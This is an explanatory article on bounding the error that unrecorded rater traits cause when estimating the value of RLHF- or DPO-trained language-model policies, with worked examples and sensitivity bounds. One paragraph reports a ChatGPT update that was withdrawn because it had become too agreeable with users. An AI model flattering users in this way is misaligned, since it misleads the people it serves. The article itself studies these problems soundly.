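# Bounding the value of a preference-trained policy when rater traits are unrecorded

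## Preference data, policy value and hidden confounding

Developers train most chatbots partly by having people compare two answers and pick one, then training the model to give the kind of answer people pick. They then estimate the trained model's value, often as the share of comparisons in which people would prefer its answers to another model's. The estimate depends on who made the comparisons and what they saw. If an unrecorded trait of the raters influenced both the answers they saw and the ones they picked, the estimate is off by an amount that no analysis of the same records can determine. Statisticians call such a trait a hidden confounder. Most methods for working out how much error it can cause come from medicine and economics, and researchers have only recently begun to apply them to language models.

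### From a choice to a trained model

A rater, who may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user, reads a prompt and two responses and chooses one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes raters doing this in dedicated annotation tools, in ChatGPT sessions that show two answers instead of one, and on the public comparison site Arena, which also accepts ties. Some annotators rate the strength of their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce these ratings to a binary choice before training. Each record then holds a prompt x, two responses y and y′, and a preference label L, which is 1 if the rater chose y and 0 if the rater chose y′.

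A label ranks two responses and gives no score to either. To get scores, developers fit a reward model r(x, y), a network that assigns a number to each response, using a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The model gives two responses with equal rewards the same chance of winning, and if the rewards differ by 1, it gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance. Fitting r means maximising the probability of the recorded choices, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). Adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between rewards.

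The reward model is then used to train the policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability for each prompt (a language model is one). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the average score minus a penalty. The penalty is β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The best policy under this objective gives each response its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this relationship to avoid training a separate reward model. It solves for r in terms of the policy, substitutes the result into the Bradley–Terry formula, and fits the policy directly to the labels.

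According to Lambert, RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and language models produce the preference labels in most of the popular open datasets for DPO-style training. Professional human annotators still produce preference data for the best-known models.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, showed that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus an average distance between the model's predicted probability that y beats y′ and the rate at which y beat y′ in the collected data. Pairs that were compared more often get more weight in this average. With enough labels, and preferences that the Bradley–Terry formula can represent, the fit therefore reproduces the collected win rates. These may differ from the win rates in the population the developer cares about, and the fitting procedure does not address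 this.

### The value of a policy

A causal analysis of preference data assumes that every rater has a verdict on every pair of responses, including pairs the rater will never see. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, write L(x; y, y′) for this potential label. They adapt the idea from the study of treatments, with the response pair in place of the drug: a patient has one outcome with a drug and another without it, and the doctor observes only one of the two.

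The average of a potential label over the target population is a win rate, g(x, y, y′) = P(L(x; y, y′) = 1), the chance that a random member of the population would prefer y to y′. The value of a policy π against a fixed reference policy π₀ averages these win rates:

The value of a policy π is V(π) = E[ g(X, Y, Y′) ], where X is drawn from the target prompts, Y from π(· | X) and Y′ from π₀(· | X).

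A policy's value is the probability that a random person judges its answer to a randomly drawn prompt better than the other policy's answer. A value of 0.5 means that the two policies perform equally well.

A result in *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) supports using the win rate as the target. The paper sets two requirements for an evaluation that uses only preference data. For a single prompt and a single response on each side, the score must rise with the probability that the policy's response wins. When the prompts, the policy or the opponent are mixtures, the score must be the same mixture of the separate scores. Zhang and Ranganath proved that only the win rate meets both requirements, up to an increasing function applied to the probabilities before averaging. Average utility is another possible target, but it needs assumptions beyond the comparisons themselves.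 The proof identifies what to estimate, but it takes the true preference probabilities as given and so doesn't establish whether a particular set of labels is enough to estimate the win rate.

### Estimating the value from logged labels

A developer could compare two policies by showing their answers to a random sample of people. Often, though, the developer wants to estimate a new policy's value from existing labels, which were collected on another policy's responses. Reweighting adjusts for this difference. If the new policy gives a response three times as often as the old one did, each choice of that response counts three times.

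Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, state the formula for the common case in which the reference policy generated both logged responses. With w(y, x) = π(y | x) / π₀(y | x),

V(π) = ½ E[ w(Y, X) L + w(Y′, X) (1 − L) ].

Each comparison is used twice, with each response treated once as the new policy's answer and once as the opponent's, which explains the factor of one half. If the reference policy gives answers A and B equally often and the new policy gives A 90% of the time, a choice of A gets weight 1.8 and a choice of B gets 0.2.

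When the logged pairs come from somewhere else, the divisor is the propensity e(y, y′ | x), the probability that a given pair appears. Over n sessions the estimate is

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ [ π(Yᵢ | Xᵢ) π₀(Y′ᵢ | Xᵢ) / e(Yᵢ, Y′ᵢ | Xᵢ) ] Lᵢ.

Inverse propensity weighting weights each label by the inverse of the probability that its response pair appeared, so a label on a pair with a one-in-five chance of appearing counts as five labels. This applies to response pairs the weighting that *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) uses for treatments.

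The weighted average is unbiased only under three conditions. First, the recorded label must be the rater's potential label for the pair on the screen, which is seldom in doubt. Second, there must be overlap, meaning that every response the new policy may give had a positive chance of appearing in the data, since no weight can make up for a response that nobody judged. Third, there must be unconfoundedness, meaning that, given what the log records, which pair appears is unrelated to how the rater would judge it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain that under these conditions, the win rate among people who saw a pair equals the win rate in the whole population.

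Overlap is already a strong assumption for text, because any log contains only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest requiring it only for the features that influence raters, such as length, style or correctness, and not for the exact wording.

Unconfoundedness is harder still, because nobody can confirm it from a log. Kallus and Zhou distinguish the nominal propensity, which conditions only on recorded data and can be estimated from the log, from the true propensity, which also conditions on the hidden part (in their definition, the outcome the person would have had) and cannot be estimated. Unconfoundedness means that the two are equal, and checking this would require raters' verdicts on pairs they never saw. Model leaderboards rely on a version of the same assumption. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and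 colleagues (2026) assume that the missing labels are missing at random given the prompt, and call this assumption standard.

Kallus and Zhou test their method on a well-known medical case in which the assumption of no hidden confounding failed. An observational study associated hormone replacement therapy with 40 to 50% less coronary heart disease, but the parallel clinical trial had to stop its hormone arm early because heart disease was dangerously more common in that arm.

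### Experts and technical answers

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar illustrate confounding with medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like the jargon. A simplified version with invented numbers makes the size of the error easy to see.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one technical and one plain. The new policy always gives the technical answer and the reference policy always gives the plain one, so the policy value is the win rate of technical over plain. Half the raters are experts, who prefer the technical answer 90% of the time. The other half prefer it 30% of the time, so the true value is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60.

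Now suppose that the pair appears in 80% of the experts' sessions and in 20% of the others'. In the remaining sessions raters compare something else. The log does not record expertise. In 1,000 sessions the expected counts are:

| Raters | Sessions | Sessions with the pair | Choices of the technical answer | Choices if everyone had seen the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 500 | 400 | 360 | 450 |
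| Others | 500 | 100 | 30 | 150 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 390 (78%) | 600 (60%) |

The developer sees only the bottom row, without its last cell, and concludes that the technical answer wins 78% of the time, which is 18 points too high.

Reweighting does not help, because only the nominal propensity is available. The pair appears in half of all sessions, so every label gets weight 2, and the estimate is still 390 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.78. If the log had an extra column showing whether each rater was an expert, the true propensities could be used instead. An expert's label would then get weight 1/0.8 = 1.25 and anyone else's 1/0.2 = 5, and the estimate would be (360 × 1.25 + 30 × 5) / 1,000 = 0.60.

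The error in the observed win rate is the product of two gaps. Experts are 80% of the people who judged the pair but 50% of the population, a gap of 0.3, and their preference for the technical answer exceeds that of the others by 0.6, so the error is 0.18. If either gap were zero, there would be no error. For example, if experts and non-experts were equally likely to see the pair, there would still be preference heterogeneity, but the observed win rate would be the correct 0.60. Disagreement causes bias only when expertise affects which pairs raters see, as it can when raters write their own prompts.

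Training on these labels carries their error into the policy. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't cause this, since with only two responses it can fit any win rate exactly. A win rate of 0.78 gives a reward gap of log(0.78/0.22), about 1.27, whereas representative labels would have given 0.41. If the starting model gives each answer half the time and β is 0.5, the best policy under the RLHF objective gives the technical answer 93% of the time instead of 69%. Using DPO instead would not correct this, because it has the same optimum given the same labels.

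### Why more labels leave the error in place

Collecting more labels makes the developer more certain of a confounded estimate without correcting its bias. With 100 labels, the usual 95% confidence interval around the estimate of 0.78 runs from about 0.70 to 0.86. With 10,000 it runs from 0.772 to 0.788, and with a million it extends less than a tenth of a percentage point either way. The true value of 0.60 lies outside all three intervals.

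Economists have a standard way of separating sampling error from problems of identification. They reason as if the exact probability distribution of the observations were known, an approach that Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces to a 1949 proposal by Koopmans. This assumption removes sampling error, the scatter from having finitely many observations. Any uncertainty that remains is a problem of identification, and more data of the same kind cannot remove it, though better data may.

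In the example, a log of unlimited length establishes that the pair appears in half the sessions and that the technical answer wins 78% of those. These facts fit the story about experts, but they also fit a world in which everybody prefers the technical answer with probability 0.78 and a coin toss decides who sees the pair. The true win rate in that second world is 0.78. The true win rates differ only because of the raters who never saw the pair, 42% of whom would choose the technical answer in the first world and 78% in the second. Collecting more sessions cannot distinguish the two worlds, because the pair would be missing from half of the new sessions too.

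Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study language-model logs in which an unrecorded user state affects both which model people use and how they rate it. In their setting, a log of any size cannot identify how good the models are without some randomised data. Automated judges have a related problem. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, note that if a model acting as judge is biased towards long answers, more judgments make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

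We have to look outside preference data for a case where the error has been measured. Surveys provide one, though there the problem is who responds. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of vaccine uptake in India in 2021 with the government's count. The larger survey had a median sample of 25,000 and an average error of 37%, while the smaller had a median sample of 2,700 and an average error of 14%.

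Partial identification uses data and assumptions to narrow a quantity to a range. Manski writes that for most of the twentieth century, researchers instead treated identification as all or nothing, either assuming enough to get a single number or giving up. Without any assumptions about the raters who never saw the pair, the technical answer's win rate could be anything from 0.39 (if none of them would choose it) to 0.89 (if all of them would). Assuming a limit on how strongly a hidden trait can affect what raters see would narrow that range. But stronger assumptions make the conclusion less believable, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". Assuming unconfoundedness narrows the range to a single value, 0.78, which is wrong in this example.

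## How rater traits come to affect which responses are shown

In the worked example, experts saw the technical pair four times as often as other raters did, and the log did not include the reason. How the developer collects the labels determines whether this can happen with real preference data. Two groups of researchers have studied this and seem at first to disagree.

### Random assignment and self-written prompts

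Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, argue that crowdsourced labels amount to a randomised experiment. A crowdsourcing platform assigns texts at random, so an annotator's traits cannot influence which text they read. When readers choose for themselves, their traits can influence what they read. People who use hate speech are more likely to engage with hateful posts and to rate them highly, so a model trained on their ratings could learn that readers like hateful text.

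Let Y(x) be the rating an annotator would give to text x. If texts are assigned at random, the text an annotator receives is independent of that annotator's full set of ratings {Y(x)}. The propensities, or the probabilities of receiving each text, are also known (1/n for each text, if each annotator gets one text from a corpus of n). Lin and colleagues also require overlap and assume that the annotators are a random draw from the population of interest. Their paper covers single texts with numerical ratings and leaves response pairs to future work, but the same reasoning applies to pairs. If a platform draws a prompt and two responses at random and gives them to whichever annotator is next, the annotator's traits don't affect which pair they see.

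Kobalczyk and van der Schaar consider a different way of collecting data, in which a user types a query, gets two responses and picks one. They count the prompt, along with the two responses, as part of the treatment. Their version of unconfoundedness is therefore stricter than the one that holds the prompt fixed, because the potential label L(x; y, y′) must be independent of the prompt X as well as of the responses Y and Y′.

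Raters who write their own prompts can violate this assumption. In the medical example, a rater's expertise affects the prompt, which affects the responses, and expertise also affects the label. If a researcher assigned the prompts at random, expertise would still affect the label but not the treatment, leaving only preference heterogeneity.

The two papers agree that random assignment removes confounding, but they make different assumptions about how labels are collected, and the word "crowdsourced" could describe either. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' practices, quotes Anthropic's 2022 account of crowdworkers who wrote their own messages on any topic of interest, and reports that the company's later work gives no further information on how it selects prompts. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators also wrote a prompt before choosing between two responses.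 *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is closer to what Lin and colleagues assume. Its creators took prompts from existing collections of chatbot conversations, generated the responses with two different models, and required three to five independent annotators for each sample.

### When the prompt is the only path

Letting raters write their own prompts does not by itself cause confounding if the analyst compares responses to the same prompt. Frauen and colleagues take this approach in their overview of causal methods, treating the prompt as context and only the response pair as the treatment. If the system samples both responses from the recorded prompt alone, two people who type the same words have the same chance of seeing any given pair, whatever their traits. Unconfoundedness then holds given the prompt.

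To see what the labels then measure, let g_c(x, y, y′) be the win rate among raters with trait c. The average label for a pair is

P(L = 1 | x, y, y′) = Σ_c P(c | x, y, y′) g_c(x, y, y′).

If the responses depend only on the prompt, the pair shown gives no further information about the rater, so P(c | x, y, y′) = P(c | x). The average label is therefore the win rate among the people who write prompt x.

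Suppose experts write 80% of the instances of a niche medical prompt. With the earlier preferences, the technical answer wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 of the comparisons, while its win rate in a population that is half experts is still 0.60. Both figures match the confounded example, but here 0.78 is the correct estimate of how the people who ask this question would judge the answers. The developer makes an 18-point error only by applying it to the whole population. Statisticians call this a problem of transport, meaning that a result is right for one population and the analyst wants to use it for another.

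For a chatbot, the people who ask the questions are usually the right population, because they read the answers. Transport becomes a problem when hired annotators write the prompts and the public uses the model, since an annotator and a member of the public may type the same question and want different answers. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because it makes the estimate correct only for the population that the annotators represent. Effects can also change between collections of texts. *Text-Transport* (2023) presents a method for transporting them, and reports that the effects of text on users' responses to hateful content changed significantly from one collection to another.

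Transport also requires overlap. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe two groups of raters, one judging how helpful a model is and the other how harmless. The first group writes requests for assistance, and the second writes prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. If the helpfulness raters never write such prompts, the data contain no evidence of how they would judge the answers, even if each rater's objective is recorded.

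*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) draws causal graphs for two public datasets that separate the two problems. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the rater's task affects the prompt and the label but affects the responses only through the prompt. In SHP, a set of Reddit posts, the community also affects the responses directly, because its members write them. Ordinary DPO therefore averages over P(c | x) in HH-RLHF and over P(c | x, y, y′) in SHP, and only SHP has confounding given the prompt.

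Le and colleagues correct both datasets by averaging over a fixed distribution of c, which they make uniform when c has few values. In HH-RLHF, this gives helpfulness and harmlessness equal weight on every prompt, including a request for help hacking a phone. Few developers would want that weighting. Fixing the distribution amounts to choosing a new target population, and no one can tell from the data whether that choice is right.

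### Paths that bypass the recorded prompt

A trait is a confounder given the prompt only if it influences both the verdict and, by some route that the log leaves out, the responses shown. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the word more loosely, calling a shift in a rater's mood or attention a "rater state confound" once it enters the label. A tired rater may well judge differently, but tiredness is a hidden confounder in the sense used here only if it also affects which pair the rater sees.

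**Memory and user profiles.** Many assistants store facts about a user and draw on them when they answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model answered each query twice, once with nine retrieved entries from the person's memory profile and once without. When the model was told to use memories where relevant, participants preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%, and called the rest about equal. The study selected pairs in which memory made a large difference, so these figures don't measure its effect on a typical answer. But memory alone can make two answers from the same model to the same prompt differ enough for people to prefer one.

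These researchers kept the memories. A model that remembers a user is a doctor could give technical answers, which the doctor likes, while a patient who typed the same question got plain ones. If the developer's log contained only the prompt, this would match the worked example exactly. Users do compare responses in products with memory. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists side-by-side preferences among the measures the company uses when testing new ChatGPT models on a small number of users.

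A service may send different users to different models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a router that chose a model by the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and the user's stated intent. An analyst with the full conversation could adjust for most of these factors. But smaller models took over once a user reached a usage limit, so heavy users saw more answers from these models, and a prompt doesn't reveal how much its author has used the service. OpenAI later removed the router for free users and $5 subscribers, who now get one fast model by default, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Subscription type therefore affects which model answers, and it may also be related to what people want from an answer. OpenAI can adjust for subscription type because it knows each user's subscription, but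 an outside researcher with only prompts, responses and votes cannot.

Routing by language or subject is less of a concern. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta collected annotations with a specialised multilingual model for languages other than English and a specialised coding model for code. The prompt shows its language and usually shows whether it asks for code, so comparing responses to the same prompt blocks this path. The path would remain if the choice of model depended on the annotator's project, so that a programmer's casual question also went to the coding model. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and the rest of the logged context are enough to correct for routing.

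Meta collected the Llama 2 preferences in weekly batches and used its latest chat models to gather new ones. For Llama 3, it ran six rounds, deploying new models after each, making the prompts more complex as the models improved, and giving annotators feedback on their work. Annotators therefore judged newer responses after receiving newer feedback. If an early batch paired a terse model with instructions to reward brevity, and a later batch paired a wordy model with instructions to reward thoroughness, most long answers in the pooled data would have been judged by people told to like them.

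If the batch is recorded, analysts can see when models and instructions changed together, but they may still be unable to separate the effects. If the two always change together, nobody judges the old responses under the new instructions. In Llama 3, this problem affected the reward model more than DPO, because Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data available at the time but used mainly the latest batches for DPO.

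The audience can also change over time. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) reports that answers posted to the Academia Stack Exchange forum on Mondays scored significantly higher than those posted on Fridays. Questions showed a similar pattern, and their scores rose and fell with views, which suggests that the difference came more from traffic than from quality. An effect that raises every score equally cancels out when one person compares two responses side by side, but not when a developer builds pairs from answers that collected their votes on different days.

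**Responses that raters write or edit.** Some Llama 3 annotators edited the response they had chosen or told the model how to improve it. Meta then ranked the edited version above the chosen response, and the chosen response above the rejected one. The annotator's taste therefore shaped the edited text and was also the basis for ranking it first. If an annotator likes technical language and adds some, the data will record a preference for technical language that is weak evidence of what other people would prefer. The Reddit data have a similar problem because members of a community both write the answers and vote on them.

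**Missing earlier turns.** Each response in a conversation depends on the earlier turns. Llama 3 annotators compared responses at each turn of dialogues that averaged 3.8 turns, and Meta kept the previous dialogue as part of the prompt. If a dataset kept only the last message, rater traits could again affect the responses in ways the recorded prompt doesn't capture. A user who mentioned being a nurse three messages earlier would get answers suited to a nurse, but the record would show only a short question.

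### Labels that never enter the dataset

Even if every rater sees a randomly chosen pair, the dataset may contain only some of the verdicts, which is called selective labelling. The dataset then gives P(L = 1 | x, y, y′, label kept). This can differ from the win rate among everyone who saw the pair if the verdict, or a rater trait related to it, influences whether the label is kept.

Developers cause some of this by discarding near-ties. Meta's Llama 3 annotators rated the strength of each preference on four levels, and Meta trained only on the two strongest. Suppose that 1,000 experts and 1,000 other raters all judge the technical and plain answers. The experts all feel strongly, so all 1,000 of their labels remain, and 900 favour the technical answer. Only a quarter of the others feel strongly, whichever answer they prefer, so 250 of their labels remain, and 75 favour the technical answer.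 The technical answer wins 975 of the 1,250 remaining comparisons, which is 78% again, although the true win rate is 60% and everyone saw the same pair.

Weak preferences are less reliable, which is a good reason to discard them. When ten participants in the memory study judged the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same response in 73.9% of the cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 58.6% of those where they had called it slightly better. Dropping the weak preferences makes the labels more consistent, but it also gives more influence to the kinds of people who hold strong ones.

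Users create the same problem when feedback is optional. The French government's comparison site compar:IA lets people type a prompt, read two anonymous responses and vote if they wish. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had collected over 600,000 prompts and more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. One conversation can contain several prompts but has only one overall vote, so these figures don't give a voting rate. The site requires no account, so there is little information on who voted. Termignon and colleagues warn that self-selection affects the site's model rankings.

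Their privacy filter also removes the roughly 5% of conversations that seem to contain personal data, so people who tell the model about themselves are under-represented. The team is investigating masking the personal details instead. This would avoid that selective labelling by keeping the conversations, but it could introduce confounding by hiding some of the words that shaped the responses.

The error from optional feedback can be large. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed language model whose estimated quality was 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction. Users leave feedback far more often when something breaks than when something pleases them, so raw feedback underestimates quality. These figures come from one deployment and measure the quality of single answers. In a comparison between two policies, part of the error may cancel if users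 complain equally readily about both.

The chance of feedback can depend on the response. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) considers systems that count copying an answer as a sign of approval. People often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything from an open-ended chat, even when they enjoyed it. A reward model trained on copying could therefore favour text that is useful to paste.

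In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update trained partly on users' voluntary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then withdrew it within days because the model had become too agreeable. OpenAI believes that the new reward, together with changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened the influence of its main reward signal, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Selective labelling could have affected the ratings because they were voluntary, but the episode is not evidence that it did, since users' liking for agreeable answers would be a problem even if every user had voted.

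Selective labelling and confounding need different assumptions, because a limit on how strongly a trait affects which pair appears does not limit how strongly it affects who votes. The table lists the bias that each design permits if the log omits the relevant trait or circumstance. Any design can also have a transport problem if its raters differ from the target population.

| How the labels are collected | How a trait or circumstance enters | Bias permitted |
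|---|---|---|
| Raters get prompts and response pairs at random | It affects only the verdict | Transport only |
| Raters write prompts, and the responses depend only on the recorded prompt | It affects who writes which prompt | Transport only |
| The model uses a memory or profile that the log omits | Stored facts shape the responses | Confounding |
| Usage or subscription determines the model | Different users see different models' responses | Confounding |
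| Models and annotators' instructions change together between batches | The date affects both responses and verdicts | Confounding |
| Raters write or edit responses | Their taste shapes the text and its rank | Confounding |
| The log omits earlier turns | Missing messages shape the responses | Confounding |
| The developer discards near-ties | It affects how strongly raters feel | Selective labelling |
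| Users choose whether to give feedback | It affects who responds, and to what | Selective labelling |

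## Bounds from a limit on the odds of being shown a response

Even when logged data may be confounded, an analyst can bound how far the observed win rate could be from the true one. The calculation uses the nominal propensity e and the observed win rate μ, both taken from the log, which are 0.5 and 0.78 in the expert example. It also requires an assumption about the hidden confounder, and the width of the bounds depends heavily on that assumption.

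### Bounds with no assumption about the confounder

The true win rate g averages over the raters who saw the pair and the raters who did not:

g = eμ + (1 − e)ν,

where ν is the share of the second group who would have chosen the first response. The log gives e and μ but contains no information about ν, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The true win rate therefore lies between eμ and eμ + 1 − e. Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, state these bounds for any binary treatment and outcome, and credit them to a 1990 paper by Manski and a 2000 paper by Tian and Pearl.

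For the expert example, this again gives the range from 0.39 to 0.89. The interval's width is 1 − e, which depends only on how often the pair appears, so the verdicts can shift the interval but not shorten it. Proving that the first response wins more than half the time requires eμ to exceed 0.5, which is possible only if the pair appears in more than half of all sessions. Few logs of language-model responses contain a pair nearly that often.

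Kallus and Zhou call policy learning from bounds of this kind highly conservative. The extreme values require raters to behave oddly. A true win rate of 0.39, for example, would mean that 78% of the raters who saw the technical answer chose it and that none of the others would have. An analyst who finds this implausible needs an assumption that rules it out.

### The marginal sensitivity model

The statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed such an assumption in 2006, for studies of medical treatments. Let U be the hidden confounder and e(u) the true propensity, the probability that the pair appears for a rater with U = u. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). The marginal sensitivity model assumes that, for every value u,

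1/Γ ≤ [e(u) / (1 − e(u))] / [e / (1 − e)] ≤ Γ.

With Γ = 2, learning a rater's hidden trait could at most double or halve the odds that the pair appeared. With Γ = 1, it could not change the odds, so there is no hidden confounding. The analyst cannot determine Γ from the log and has to justify its value from other knowledge.

In the expert example, the pair appears in half of all sessions, so the nominal odds are 1. The odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4 for experts and 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 for the other raters, so the smallest Γ that allows for expertise is 4. The experts' odds are 16 times the other raters', but the model compares each group with the average, so Γ depends on the mix of raters. If experts were only a tenth of the population and everyone behaved as before, the pair would appear in 26% of sessions, and the smallest Γ would be 11.4.

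By Bayes' rule, the nominal odds divided by the true odds equal a trait's frequency among raters who did not see the pair divided by its frequency among those who did. So Γ also limits how much a trait's frequency can differ between the two groups. Experts are 80% of the raters who saw the technical answer and 20% of those who did not, which is again a factor of 4.

*Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (Dorn and Guo, 2021) points out that the model makes no assumption about how the propensity depends on U or how many traits U contains. Unlike some rival models, it also sets no limit on how strongly U affects the verdict. So although expertise raises the chance of choosing the technical answer from 30% to 90%, the bounds have to allow for a trait that raises it from 0% to 100%.

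### Bounds for a binary label

The derivation starts from the raters who saw the pair and reweights them to resemble everyone. Raters with trait u are over-represented among them by a factor of e(u)/e, so each of their labels needs the weight W = e/e(u). The true win rate is then the weighted average

g = E[ W L | pair shown ].

Nobody can calculate W, because e(u) is unknown, but Γ confines it to a range. Since 1/e(u) = 1 + (1 − e(u))/e(u), and the last term lies between 1/Γ and Γ times (1 − e)/e, multiplying by e gives

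w₋ = e + (1 − e)/Γ ≤ W ≤ w₊ = e + (1 − e)Γ.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* (2023) gives the same limits for Tan's model.

The weights only change the proportions of the different kinds of rater, so they must also average 1 among the raters who saw the pair. *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) uses this constraint and the same limits for each step of a sequence of medical decisions.

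With a binary label, only two averages matter. Let a be the average weight of the labels that favour the first response and b the average weight of the rest. Then g = μa, and the constraint says that μa + (1 − μ)b = 1. Because a is at least w₋, the win rate is at least μw₋. Because b is at most w₊, the win rate, which equals 1 − (1 − μ)b, is also at least 1 − (1 − μ)w₊. Both statements hold, so the larger number is the lower bound. The same reasoning in the other direction gives the upper bound:

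lower bound = max{ μw₋, 1 − (1 − μ)w₊ }

upper bound = min{ μw₊, 1 − (1 − μ)w₋ }.

For the expert example with Γ = 4, w₋ is 0.625 and w₊ is 2.5. The lower bound is the larger of 0.78 × 0.625 = 0.4875 and 1 − 0.22 × 2.5 = 0.45. The upper bound is the smaller of 0.78 × 2.5 = 1.95 and 1 − 0.22 × 0.625 = 0.8625. The resulting interval, from 0.4875 to 0.8625, contains the true win rate of 0.60.

This interval is also the narrowest that the data and the assumption allow, so statisticians would call its bounds sharp. For example, 0.4875 is possible if 48.75% of people prefer the technical answer and see the pair in 80% of their sessions, while everyone else sees it in about 21% of theirs. Both groups' odds of seeing the pair are within a factor of 4 of the nominal odds. The pair would still appear in half of all sessions, and the technical answer would still win 78% of them, so no analysis of the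 log could rule out this case.

The table gives the bounds for other values of Γ and the range for ν, the share of raters who never saw the pair but would have chosen the technical answer.

| Γ | Raters who never saw the pair (ν) | All raters (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| 1.5 | 0.670 to 0.853 | 0.725 to 0.817 |
| 2 | 0.560 to 0.890 | 0.670 to 0.835 |
| 3 | 0.340 to 0.927 | 0.560 to 0.853 |
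| 3.55 | 0.220 to 0.938 | 0.500 to 0.859 |
| 4 | 0.195 to 0.945 | 0.488 to 0.863 |
| 10 | 0.078 to 0.978 | 0.429 to 0.879 |
| No limit | 0 to 1 | 0.390 to 0.890 |

As Γ grows without limit, w₋ falls to e and the formulas become Manski's worst-case bounds. A developer who only wants to know whether the technical answer is more popular can find the Γ at which the lower bound falls to one half. When e is 0.5, this happens at Γ = μ/(1 − μ), where both expressions for the lower bound equal 0.5. Here that is 0.78/0.22, or about 3.55, so the technical answer wins a majority unless some hidden trait changes the odds of seeing the pair by a factor of more than 3.55. Expertise changes them by a factor of 4 in this example, so the developer cannot settle the question from the log, even though the technical answer does win. Conclusions are weaker for rarer pairs. If the pair appeared in a tenth of sessions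 with the same observed win rate, the lower bound would fall to one half at a Γ of 2.41.

When nearly all raters agree, it takes much more confounding to overturn the result. If 98% of the raters who saw the technical answer had chosen it, the bounds at Γ = 4 would be 0.95 and 0.99, compared with worst-case bounds of 0.49 and 0.99. The lower bound stays high because people who dislike the answer would be 2% of the raters who saw it, so they could be at most 8% of those who did not.

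The lower bound in the expert example falls to the true value, 0.60, at a Γ of 2.64, well below 4. The difference arises because Kallus and Zhou's definition makes the true propensity depend on the verdict itself rather than on a trait that influences it. People who would choose the technical answer see the pair in 65% of their sessions (390 out of 600), while those who would choose the other answer see it in 27.5% (110 out of 400). The odds for the second group differ from the nominal odds by a factor of 2.64, and those for the first group differ by less. Γ must be larger when expertise is the confounder because expertise predicts the verdict imperfectly, so each verdict group mixes experts with others and has less extreme propensities.

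Dorn and Guo note that their results hold under either definition, so the formulas stay the same and only the appropriate Γ changes. A Γ large enough for all the hidden traits together is also large enough for the verdict. An analyst who bases Γ on differences in what experts and other raters see may therefore get a wider interval than necessary, though it is valid if expertise is the only hidden trait that matters.

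### Weights that contradict the log

Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya popularized Tan's model in 2019 with a simpler calculation. Their method tries every set of weights within the permitted range, divides the weighted sum of the outcomes by the sum of the weights, and reports the smallest and largest results as the ends of an interval. Dorn and Guo proved that these intervals are too wide, even with unlimited data, because some of the weights are inconsistent with the logged data.

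For the expert example with Γ = 4, the earlier method gives an interval from 0.47 to 0.93, while the sharp interval is 0.49 to 0.86. Its upper bound of 0.93 comes from giving every choice of the technical answer a weight of 2.5 and every other choice a weight of 0.625. These weights correspond to a population in which 93% of people prefer the technical answer but see the pair in only 20% of their sessions, while the rest see it in 80%. In that population the pair would appear in 24% of all sessions, but it appears in 50% of the sessions in the log.

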